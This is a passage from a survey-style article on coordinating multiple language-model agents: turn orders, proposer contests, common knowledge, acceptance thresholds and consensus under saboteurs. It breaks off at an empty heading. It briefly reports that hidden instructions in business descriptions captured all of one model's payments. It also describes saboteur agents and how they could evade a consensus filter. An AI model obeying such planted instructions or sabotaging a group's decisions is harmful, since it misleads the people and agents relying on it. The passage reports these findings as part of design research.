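Position matters more when the options are alike. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) had two small GPT-5.4 models choose between identical software tools, and the tool listed first had a 72-point advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, chose the first tool only 21% of the time. When only one tool covered the regions or languages the job required, position had no effect on the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Position can still sway current models when the options differ. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37%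 Of The Time* reports that nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, bought an obviously fake offer 65% of the time when it came first among ten listings and 34% when it came later.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* comes closer to testing whether the order of offers affects newer models, but each buyer faced only one seller, who always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually negotiated diligently, whereas GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of tasks. Yet all four paid close to the buyer's limit. The newer models therefore don't simply take the first offer, but the benchmark doesn't show whether they would wait for a rival's proposal.

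An agent that opens quickly may also influence deals between other agents. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer shifted the opening offers of agents on the other side, which then varied much less.

### Spending effort to become the proposer

If speed or effort wins the right to propose, agents will spend resources on it. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, combine Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model with a contest held before each proposal. If agent i makes effort xᵢ, its recognition probability is

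pᵢ = (αᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + βᵢ) / (the sum of the same expression over all agents).

The function fᵢ describes how effectively the agent turns effort into output. The designer chooses the weight αᵢ, which multiplies this output, and the head start βᵢ, which the agent gets without any effort.

In the simplest case, f(x) = x, effort costs x, all weights are 1 and nobody has a head start. If becoming the proposer adds S to an agent's payoff, each of n equal agents spends S(n − 1)/n². With three agents, a total of 1 to divide and a discount factor of 0.9, the voting rule determines how much they spend:

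| Who must accept | Gain from becoming proposer | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposer | 1 | 0.67 |
| A majority | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Unanimity reduces spending because the proposer has to leave more for the others. Some spending remains because a refusal leads to another contest, and responders accept less to avoid spending on it. Huseyin Yildirim showed in 2007 that requiring more votes reduces total effort among equal agents.

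Fu and colleagues recommend the opposite for a designer who values effort. The best rule then lets the proposer decide alone, even if the designer's only aim is to equalise the chances of proposing. This makes sense when effort produces something useful, such as a better plan. When agents merely race to respond, the designer should prefer unanimity or remove the race.

A race for the right to propose can be especially wasteful because the agent that puts in the most effort wins outright. Nageeb Ali modelled the choice of proposer this way in 2015, as an auction in which losers also pay their bids. In the basic version, equal agents competing for a fixed prize together spend its whole value on average. The right to propose in the two-plan game is worth 2, so two agents could waste half of their joint payoff of 4.

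Head starts can remove the incentive to spend. In the simple contest between two agents, giving each a head start of a quarter of the prize makes further effort unprofitable, and the contest becomes a fair lottery. Adjusting the weights to even the odds can instead increase spending. If one agent must spend twice as much as the other for the same effort, it has a one in three chance of winning, and together they spend 44% of the prize. Doubling the weaker agent's weight gives them equal odds but raises their combined spending to 50%.

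The designer could also sell the turn and return the money to the group. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, agents bid less than the turn is worth to them, so the agent that values it most can lose. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* finds that in simulated markets the value lost this way is often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. An auction also favours owners with more money.

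### Sharing turns by weight

If agents should propose at different rates, the designer can give each agent a weight and draw the proposer at random in proportion to the weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, agents A, B and C propose with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This gives the right shares in the long run, but six draws give A, B and C exactly three, two and one turns only 14% of the time, and C gets no turn at all 33% of the time.

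A weighted rotation gives exact shares in every cycle. Before each turn, every agent receives credit equal to its weight. The agent with the most credit proposes and pays back 6, the sum of the weights. Here A wins ties:

| Turn | Credit before choosing (A, B, C) | Proposer | Credit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | A | −3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 2 | B | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 3 | A | −3, 0, 3 |
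| 4 | 0, 2, 4 | C | 0, 2, −2 |
| 5 | 3, 4, −1 | B | 3, −2, −1 |
| 6 | 6, 0, 0 | A | 0, 0, 0 |

The rotation is better for agents that meet often, because no agent waits longer than one cycle for its share. The random draw is better for agents that meet once or can exploit a known order. With either method, weights should go to owners rather than to individual agents, so that an owner gains nothing by splitting one agent into several.

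Giving abler agents more turns is not a good way to use differences in ability. If three agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and take turns in proportion to their log-odds weights, a group that follows each proposal is right about 82% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time if it always followed the most accurate agent. Weighted turns make more sense when the agents' owners have different interests and some have more at stake.

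### Comparing proposals before choosing

The agent that receives proposals can avoid rewarding speed by waiting until a deadline and then comparing everything that has arrived. If response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten seconds, a 30-second window catches 95% of proposals, and catches all three of a set of three 86% of the time. If each proposal's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first is worth 0.5 on average and the best of three is worth 0.75. Waiting for all three is therefore better than accepting the first, unless the delay reduces the value by more than a third.

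Closing a window doesn't remove the effect of order, because the agent still reads the proposals one after another. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of options. Seeing a strong option first can make the next one look unacceptable. In one example, five voters all see option a before option b. Two approve only a, the other three, who prefer b, approve both, and a wins. If each voter saw their favourite first, those three could approve only b, and b would win. The paper proves that no voting rule of this kind is immune to order in the strictest sense unless it ignores the votes altogether.

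The designer should therefore shuffle the proposals separately for each agent that judges them, so that no proposal always benefits from its position. However, shuffling can hide position bias in tests. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that an agent that always takes the first of two options will choose each product half the time when the order is balanced, which looks like indifference. A test should therefore also record how often the agent chooses each position.

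A fixed format makes comparison easier. In Wang's tests, some tools had sales language in their descriptions but a numerical limit too low for the task. The smallest GPT-5.4 model picked the suitable tool 49% of the time when the descriptions were in prose and 88% when they listed the limits in separate fields without the sales language. The effect of position also fell, from 71 points to 20.

### Letting receivers judge confidence

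Agents could also weight one another by confidence, which can vary from question to question. But if agents report their own confidence, a faulty or dishonest one can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting by self-reported confidence with a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, drops up to three of the lowest-scoring ones if they score below its own, and then revises its answer.

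The group had four strong agents, two weak ones and a saboteur that always reported a confidence of 1.0. When every agent could communicate with every other, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Self-reported confidence | Confidence judged by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (30 questions) | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Mathematics (100 problems) | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |

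Having receivers do the judging prevented the collapse but hardly improved average accuracy. It also takes one model call per agent for the first answer and two more per agent in every round, so seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds.

The method relies on judges that can recognise a good answer. Agents that share a blind spot will give high scores to the same mistake, as in the telescope example. Judges can also be manipulated. In Bansal and colleagues' market, businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions received all of GPT-4o's payments, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. If the agents compete, an owner can tell its agent to give every rival a low score. Receiver-judged confidence therefore works better when the agents share a goal and someone can check their answers.

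### Whether weights are worth the trouble

Owners can dispute any set of weights, and they have a reason to manipulate the measurements used to set them. An owner can train its agent for the qualifying test or exaggerate how much it has at stake. Small tests make disputes over weights hard to settle. An agent that gets 18 of 20 tasks right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so its log-odds weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.5.

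Voting weights can also give agents more or less power than their share of the votes. If A, B and C have 3, 2 and 1 votes and a proposal needs four, nothing passes without A, and B's extra vote gives it no advantage over C. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If proposals need unanimous agreement and the agents get turns to propose in the same 3:2:1 ratio, their expected shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Weighting the turns is therefore more predictable than weighting the votes when the agents' interests differ.

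This objection justifies making equal weight per owner the default, but the designer can still use ability where it would change the outcome. Before introducing weights, it makes sense to apply them to past decisions and see which ones change. For example, log-odds weights based on the four models' science scores would not change any three-to-one vote in Tian and colleagues' group. The weights would matter only when no answer had a majority, which happened in 14.1% of tasks. In those tasks, the designer could keep equal votes and use measured ability only to break ties.

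## Checking what the agents know in common

A group can have a sensible rotation or fair weights and still fail because one agent doesn't know the rule, or doubts that its partner does. Suppose it is agent 1's turn in the two-plan game and the agents choose simultaneously. If agent 2 thinks it is its own turn, it picks plan B while agent 1 picks plan A, and both get 0.

### What a turn order needs the agents to know

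Each agent has to know who goes first and be fairly sure that the others know it too. How sure it must be depends on the payoffs. Say agent 2 believes with probability p that agent 1 knows the order and will choose plan A, and that agent 1 will otherwise choose plan B. Agent 2 earns p on average by following the order and 3(1 − p) by choosing plan B, so it should follow the order only if p is at least 3/4. Agent 1 can tolerate more doubt than agent 2, which has to give way. With the same doubt about agent 2, agent 1 earns 3p on average from plan A and 1 − p from plan B, so it should follow the order if p is at least 1/4.

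A proposer also has to know how others will read its proposal. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) shows this with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and build stacks in ascending order. Player A sees that B holds a 1 and C holds a 2, and tells C about the 2. If B knows how A plays, B works out that it must hold the 1 and plays it, and C can then play the 2, so one hint gets two cards played. But A can safely give this hint only if it knows that B knows how A plays.

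Language models can misjudge what they know in common. In a small version of Hanabi run by Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to two of GPT-5.2's cards, one of them useless. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would point only to playable cards, played the useless one and lost the game.

A reliable channel doesn't by itself make an agent's choice common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two agents that exchange the numbers 0 and 1 without error and must settle on one of the numbers. One agent picks the smaller number but doesn't announce its choice. They prove that the choice becomes common knowledge only if the agent's way of choosing was already common knowledge.

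### Why confirmations never settle the matter

Computer scientists study the problem of unreliable messages through a story about two generals. Their armies camp on opposite sides of an enemy and win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger. One general proposes a time. The other agrees but doesn't know whether the reply arrived, so the first sends a confirmation, which may also be lost.

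No number of messages can guarantee that neither general attacks alone. In a plan that works with the fewest possible messages, the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The receiver must then also attack either way, so the last message was unnecessary. The same argument applies to every other message, so the generals would attack without communicating at all, even though they began with no plan to attack. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack must be common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that agents can't gain common knowledge that a message has arrived if there is no limit on how long delivery might take.

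*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even agents that can tolerate an occasional failure may not escape this result. Suppose two agents normally use order A, but a fault on one day in ten makes order B better. Each agent earns 10 if both use the right order and 0 if both use the wrong one. If they use different orders, the agent using B loses 20 and the other gets 0. Only agent 1 can see the fault. When a fault occurs, agent 1's computer sends agent 2 a message, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives until one goes missing. The network loses 1% of messages.

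If agent 2 receives nothing, there is almost certainly no fault, so it uses A. Now suppose agent 1 sees a fault but gets no confirmation. Either its message was lost (probability 0.01) or the message arrived and the reply was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that agent 2 never heard is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 50.25%.

If agent 1 switches to B, it earns at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20 = −5.08. Staying with A earns it 0, so it stays. Agent 2 faces the same calculation if it received the first message but no reply to its own confirmation, because there is a 50.25% chance that agent 1 is in the position just described. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither agent ever switches, even though the computers exchange an average of 100 messages on a day with a fault.

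Fewer messages work better. If agent 1 sends one message and expects no reply, it is 99% sure that agent 2 knows, and switching earns it 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average. Both agents then use B on 99% of the days with a fault. With one message and one reply, the figure is 98%. Open-ended confirmation fails because an agent that hears nothing back always faces about even odds that its last message was lost. A designer should therefore fix the number of messages in advance and have the agent that sends the last one act without waiting for an answer.

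According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's result also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. So announcing a turn order at a series of overlapping meetings is not the same as announcing it to everyone together.

### When near-certainty is enough

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. The required p depends on what a mismatch costs. If matching on the new order gains G and switching alone loses L, switching pays when

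pG ≥ (1 − p)L, or p ≥ L / (G + L).

In the example, p must be at least 20/30, or about 67%. Open-ended confirmations leave an agent about 50% sure, and the single message leaves it 99% sure.

Someone outside the group can give both agents this confidence at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the informed player with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate on the riskier but more rewarding option if messages fail rarely enough, where the acceptable failure rate depends on the payoffs. If a mediator sends each agent a separate message and the network loses 1% of them, an agent that receives one can be 99% sure that its partner did too. With the payoffs above, the agents could coordinate at any loss rate up to a third.

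An agent needs to be more certain before switching when a mismatch would be worse. If the penalty for switching alone were 1,000 instead of 20, an agent would need to be 99.01% sure, slightly more than the mediator's single message provides. Sending each agent two copies would raise its certainty to 99.99%, as long as the copies are lost independently.

### Acting jointly on what agents can both see

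Agents can also have common knowledge without exchanging messages. If two robots see each other and know how far the other can see, whatever is in both fields of view is common knowledge between them. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduced MACKRL, an early training method that relies on this and has three levels of controller. A selector first divides the agents into pairs, using only what the whole group knows in common. A controller for each pair then uses what those two agents know in common either to pick a joint action for them or to delegate. If it delegates, each agent picks its own action using everything it has observed.

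Every agent has a copy of the controllers, so both members of a pair calculate the same joint action and each carries out its own part. A pair acting jointly has to ignore whatever only one of them sees, which is why the controller can delegate instead.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this in a one-step game in which a coin toss decided which of two payoff tables applied. Sometimes a signal made it common knowledge which table was in use. Otherwise, each agent had a separate chance of seeing the table and couldn't tell whether its partner had seen it. MACKRL performed as well as independent agents when there was no common knowledge, and as well as a central controller when common knowledge was at its maximum. In between, it did better than both agents that always acted independently and agents that used only common knowledge.

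Real sensors are noisy, so the two agents may disagree about what they both see and calculate different probabilities for the same joint actions. Suppose agent 1's copy of the controller gives joint action X a probability of 0.7 and agent 2's copy gives it 0.6, with the rest going to Y. If each agent draws separately, they choose different joint actions 46% of the time. MACKRL gives both agents the same random number between 0 and 1. Agent 1 picks X if the number is below 0.7 and agent 2 picks X if it is below 0.6, so they differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 10% of the time. With three or more joint actions, this method can produce more mismatches than necessary, but the best known alternative requires much more computation. When the researchers randomly reversed the signal that each agent saw, performance declined gradually.

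In three StarCraft II battles, MACKRL learned faster than QMIX, the leading method at the time, and reached a similar win rate. The pair controllers almost always chose a joint action when the two agents had a lot of common knowledge. However, 11 agents can form pairs in 10,395 ways, so larger teams have to choose from a limited set of pairings. The method also requires the agents to share controllers that were trained together, which agents from different companies won't have.

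### What language models assume about strangers

Hayler and colleagues studied agents that share only a description of the task. They used nine small games, each designed to isolate one coordination problem. Text agents chose one move at a time, while code agents wrote a program for the whole game in advance.

In the cat-and-dog game, Alice should signal with the light only if Bob is at least 75% likely to guess correctly from it. If he guesses from the light and is right with probability q, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, while removing the wall earns 5 and ending the game earns 1. Bob can decline to guess and collect 0.5, so he should guess from the light only if he is at least 52.5% sure. With no agreed convention, his chance of being right is 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

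Many models signalled anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned the light on as Alice, whichever animal was there, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy of removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the light as Bob.

The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. Coordination got worse, even though a model that always found the same convention natural could have used it to earn 10 every time. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but now did so in only about 5% and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Some newer models coordinate well with their copies, as Sinishaw and colleagues found in other games, so a designer has to test this for each model.

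More reasoning had mixed effects:

| Model | Measure | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Average score | 3.23 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Average score | 1.20 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Removes the wall | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Removes the wall | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | Removes the wall | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The differences between Grok 4.1 Fast's scores are small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5 mini's decline probably isn't. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the two smaller models more often invented a shared convention and assumed their partner would follow it.

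Wording can help agents coordinate when it points to only one sensible reading. In a game where one agent hints at a card and the other guesses the card, text agents did about as well as people. But wording can also create a second, competing convention. In another game, agents could coordinate on the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward.

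### Who yields in the tunnel

One member of the team, Jakob Foerster, posted a video in July 2024 of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. This caution works well with human drivers, who tend to take the initiative, but two such cars can get stuck if both yield or both try to go first.

Hayler and colleagues turned this into a game. Two agents start at opposite ends of a five-tile tunnel and must swap places, losing 1 point per turn. The middle tile holds only one agent, and if both try to enter it together, neither moves. Text agents did well when paired with their own copies. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 episodes, and GPT-5.2 failed in one. The agents choose each move after seeing the last one, which probably helps them get out of a standoff.

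Code agents did worse. Their programs failed 7% of the time when paired with the partner program that the same model had written alongside them, and 17% of the time when paired with another model's program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. When these two programs are paired, both agents wait if Claude's is heading right, and both try to enter if GPT-5.2's is.

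Using one model throughout doesn't prevent this. Claude's programs never failed with the partners written alongside them, but when the researchers paired programs from separate runs, two of the three pairs got stuck. Three pairs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that testing programs only with their original partners can miss the problem.

### A shared definition of coordination-friendly behaviour

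Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short "coordination-friendly definition" and put it in every agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent has to check whether a different signalling convention would work equally well, and whether two players in symmetric positions could swap roles.

In the cat-and-dog game, the researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, and each pair played five games. The average score was 3.3 without help and 4.3 when the prompt contained examples of successful coordination from other games. With the definition, every pair got a perfect score of 5 in every game.

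Across all nine games, the results were less even. This table shows how often text agents failed when paired with their own copies, over 50 or 100 episodes per game:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | With definition | GPT-5.2 | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Form a signalling convention over ten rounds | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
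| Signal a card, one best convention | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Signal a card, two equal conventions | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Cross a fragile bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Match choices in a large payoff table | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Match levers with scrambled numbers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues consider the failure rates without the definition high in seven of the nine games, all except the tunnel and the levers. The definition reduced failures in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2.

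However, the failure rate counts excessive caution as success. In the ten-round signalling game, a pair can earn 5 per round by always taking the safe option, or use the early rounds to establish a convention and then earn 10 per round. A score of 49.5 or less counted as a failure, so a pair that always played safe would score 50 and never fail. With the definition, Grok's failure rate fell from 4% to zero, but its average score also fell from 95.8 to 50. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 82.7 to 50.

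In the bridge game, the agents were cautious in a different way. The bridge collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if both agents stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to cross while the other holds back. With the definition, Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16, which means the collapses had almost stopped. But its failure rate rose to 30% because the agents kept waiting for each other. The definition discourages agents from adopting arbitrary roles like the ones in this game.

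Code agents gained less from the definition. With it, failures between different models fell from 51% to 1% in the cat-and-dog game and from 17% to 11% in the tunnel, but rose from 3% to 16% in the card game with two equal conventions. Without the definition, nearly all the models had matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, so the definition discouraged a convention that worked.

The researchers also had a program search for a better definition. It produced a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that still make sense if the partner interprets the situation differently. This improved Grok's results further and brought modest gains when different models wrote code for each other, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with arbitrary roles. A published turn order can resolve it, because agents no longer have to guess which role is theirs. The definition should then make an exception for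 conventions announced to the whole group.

### Losing track of who knows what

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models keep track of what their partner knows. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers use the term "epistemic Schelling point" for a word that both players should choose. The term refers to Thomas Schelling's idea that people can coordinate on an option that stands out.

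The best word depends on what each player knows about the other. If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, "stitches" is best because it fits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon is likely to pick "scalpel", so the tailor should too. If neither knows, the best choice is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession. The prompts always told both players exactly what the other knew.

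The study tested 14 models on 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found the expected word in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models found it in about 20–30% of games, compared with 6% for random choices. When neither knew, most found it in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about their partner's knowledge. With other prompts, nearly all of them failed, and even Gemini struggled.

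Rocca and colleagues sorted the errors in the models' written reasoning into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and meaning | Linking a word to the wrong profession | Both players informed |
| Tracking knowledge | Assuming that the partner knows something it doesn't | One player informed |
| Carrying out the strategy | Picking the word that fits one's own profession | Neither player informed |

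Some models tracked both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word, so an agent that can describe the situation accurately may not act on that description.

One reason to be careful with these results is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-performing model, also wrote the scenarios and classified the errors. In addition, there were only ten scenarios and no human players for comparison, most of the models were small, and each model played only with a copy of itself. Still, the condition in which only one player is informed closely resembles a common problem with turn-taking, where one agent has received a new turn order and its partner has not. If the informed agent knows its partner has not received the new order, it should follow the one its partner still expects.

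### Testing for shared knowledge

A designer outside the group should send the turn order directly to every agent, so that no agent relies on another to pass it on. The notice should include who goes first, which agents have received it, and how to read a proposal, including any labels or coordinates. For two cars at a tunnel, "the car heading east goes first" settles the order. A version number lets agents detect when they are following different notices.

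Before the task starts, the designer can ask each agent privately who goes first, whether the others know this, and what the responder will do after a particular proposal. The questions should be private because agents that hear each other's answers may copy them. The answers show which part of the shared knowledge is missing. The designer should then compare the answers with what the agents do, since agents don't always act on what they say. The designer can also withhold the notice from one agent and tell the others that it wasn't notified, to see whether they adapt.

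The agents can supplement the notice by exchanging messages, but the designer should test how many rounds of messages they need, because one round was not enough in the dining philosophers problem.

Cross-play is essential, and each pair should swap roles. Five agents give 25 ordered pairs, and only five of those are self-play. The designer should also pair agents from separate runs of the same model, because Claude's tunnel programs failed only in that test and when paired with other models. The average can hide a single pair that always gets stuck, so the results for each pair matter. Even 50 episodes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 7%, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,800 such episodes.

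Finally, the designer can relabel or translate the task without changing its payoffs. Many code agents in Hayler and colleagues' study relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German. Two agents that sort alphabetically can therefore disagree about which comes first if one reads English and the other German. This test is most revealing when the designer gives the two agents different wordings of the same task and also swaps their names and their order in the prompt. If this changes who goes first, the agents are relying on the wording instead of the published order.

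## Handling refusals, delays and faulty proposers

Even when all agents know the turn order, they can reject a proposal or wait for one that never arrives. The designer must therefore decide how many acceptances a proposal needs, how long the group waits for them, and who proposes next if the proposal doesn't get them.

### How many acceptances to require

Suppose one of seven agents makes a proposal, and each of the other six independently accepts it with probability 0.8. If the proposal fails, another agent makes a new one with the same chances.

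| Acceptances needed, including the proposer's | Chance that a proposal passes | Average number of rounds | Agents needed to block it | Agents the group can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (majority) | 98.3% | 1.02 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 (supermajority) | 90.1% | 1.11 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 26.2% | 3.81 | 1 | 0 |

Majority rule is the fastest, but it lets four agents impose a plan that harms the other three, as majorities did in Ali's games. Unanimity prevents this, but it lets a single agent hold up the group, whether it has a good reason, wants a bigger share or has crashed.

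A supermajority of five out of seven also helps if some agents may be faulty. Suppose up to two can behave arbitrarily, for example by voting for two conflicting proposals. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one reliable agent belongs to both. That agent will vote for only one of the proposals, so they can't both pass. With a simple majority, two groups of four may share only one member, and if that agent is faulty, both proposals could pass. The group can also still reach five votes if two agents are silent.

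A lower threshold is useful only if the joint action can go ahead without the agents that refused. *MOPaC* (Murukannaiah and Jonker, 2022) gives the example of a meeting that most of the group can attend. Its negotiation protocol lets part of a group reach a deal and can produce several deals at once, as when friends looking for flatmates split into separate households. Two cars in a tunnel need unanimity, because an outvoted car can still block the road.

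### Stacked alternating offers, move by move

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) specifies the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which agents take turns in an order fixed beforehand. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone. A new offer cancels all earlier acceptances, and the agents reach a deal once all of them have accepted the same offer. If the deadline comes first, everyone gets the fallback outcome.

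For example, agent 1 offers plan A and agent 2 replaces it with plan B. If agents 3 and 1 then accept plan B, the negotiation ends after four moves. If agent 3 accepts but agent 1 offers plan C instead, agent 3's acceptance of plan B no longer counts. In a large group, the last agent to answer can therefore cancel a long run of acceptances.

Aydoğan and colleagues compared the stacked protocol with one in which every agent makes an offer and then everyone votes on every offer. Three agents negotiated for three minutes in ten scenarios, with 600 negotiations under each protocol. The stacked protocol gave a higher combined payoff in every scenario, by 0.06 to 0.35 out of a possible 3. The result might be different with a limit on rounds instead of minutes, because the agents lowered their demands as time passed and voting rounds take longer. With three agents, a voting round takes 12 moves,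 while a stacked round takes three. The agents got through about 15,000 stacked rounds but only 3,000 voting rounds, so they had fewer chances to find a good deal under the voting protocol.

The protocol doesn't prevent agents from repeating the same offers until the deadline. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe agents that each make a new offer only if every other agent has made at least as many. Suppose agent 2 is one offer behind the others. Agent 1 repeats an old offer, and agent 2 accepts because it prefers that offer to its own next one. Agent 3 rejects the offer by repeating one of its own. Nobody has made a new offer, so this can repeat until time runs out. The remedy was to count accepting an offer as a concession, like making a new one.

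### How many rounds random proposers need

In the stacked protocol, any agent can replace the current offer. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a procedure in which a new proposal must win a majority vote against the current one. Each round has a new, randomly drawn proposer, and the group carries out the proposal that wins the last round.

The options are points on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent possible speeds for a convoy, and each agent prefers options closer to its own ideal. The median agent's ideal then beats every other option in a majority vote. Gersbach and Valkanova ask how many rounds the group needs to reach it.

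Two rounds are often enough to reach a moderate outcome, because a proposer with extreme views risks a worse result in the second round if it doesn't compromise in the first. Suppose the agents' ideals are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one more round remains, and the current proposer's ideal is 0.2. If the group adopts 0.2, the next proposer can win with anything between 0.2 and 0.8, since both are equally far from the median of 0.5. If the next proposer is chosen at random and an agent's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome, the current proposer's expected loss is 0.144. Proposing 0.5 limits the loss to 0.09, because no later proposal can beat 0.5.

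The median option is certain to win within two rounds if agents' ideals are fairly symmetrical, or if either the starting option or the first proposer is not extreme. Otherwise, the chance that it wins in T rounds is at least 1 − (1/2)ᵀ⁻¹, which is 50% for two rounds and almost 97% for six.

The proof assumes so many voters that no single one matters, and that everyone knows how the ideals are distributed. It also assumes that the number of rounds is fixed and that agents care only about the final outcome. A group of five agents choosing between unrelated plans meets hardly any of these conditions. If a trusted controller is available, it can simply ask every agent for its ideal and pick the median, a method Gersbach and Valkanova trace to Hervé Moulin's work in 1980. This takes one round, and no agent can gain by lying about its ideal.

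### Groups that never settle

Language-model agents can fail to agree even when none of them has a stake in the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. In each round, every agent announced a number with a reason, saw the others' announcements, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

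Without any saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement:

| Games | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that saboteurs might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not told this | 75.4% |

Most failures were stalls in which the group ran out of rounds. Groups rarely agreed on an invalid number, even when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The stop vote makes stalling easier. With four saboteurs there are 12 agents, so stopping takes eight votes. If the saboteurs vote to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round.

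*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found that extra rounds didn't help in a similar game. Fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model never agreed when playing with six saboteurs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. A filter from classical distributed computing worked much better. If there may be B saboteurs, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest numbers before each honest agent sees the list. With two saboteurs, agreement rose from 10% to 100% in ten trials at the standard temperature setting.

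The filter also worked when it removed more numbers than necessary, so the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the number of saboteurs. But the saboteurs always pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter also works only on proposals that can be sorted, which rules out most written plans.

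Both studies used small models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. More generally, agents without a stake in the outcome don't need to negotiate. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, every agent received the same list of numbers, so a program that picked the middle number for all of them would have produced agreement in one round.

### Replacing a faulty leader

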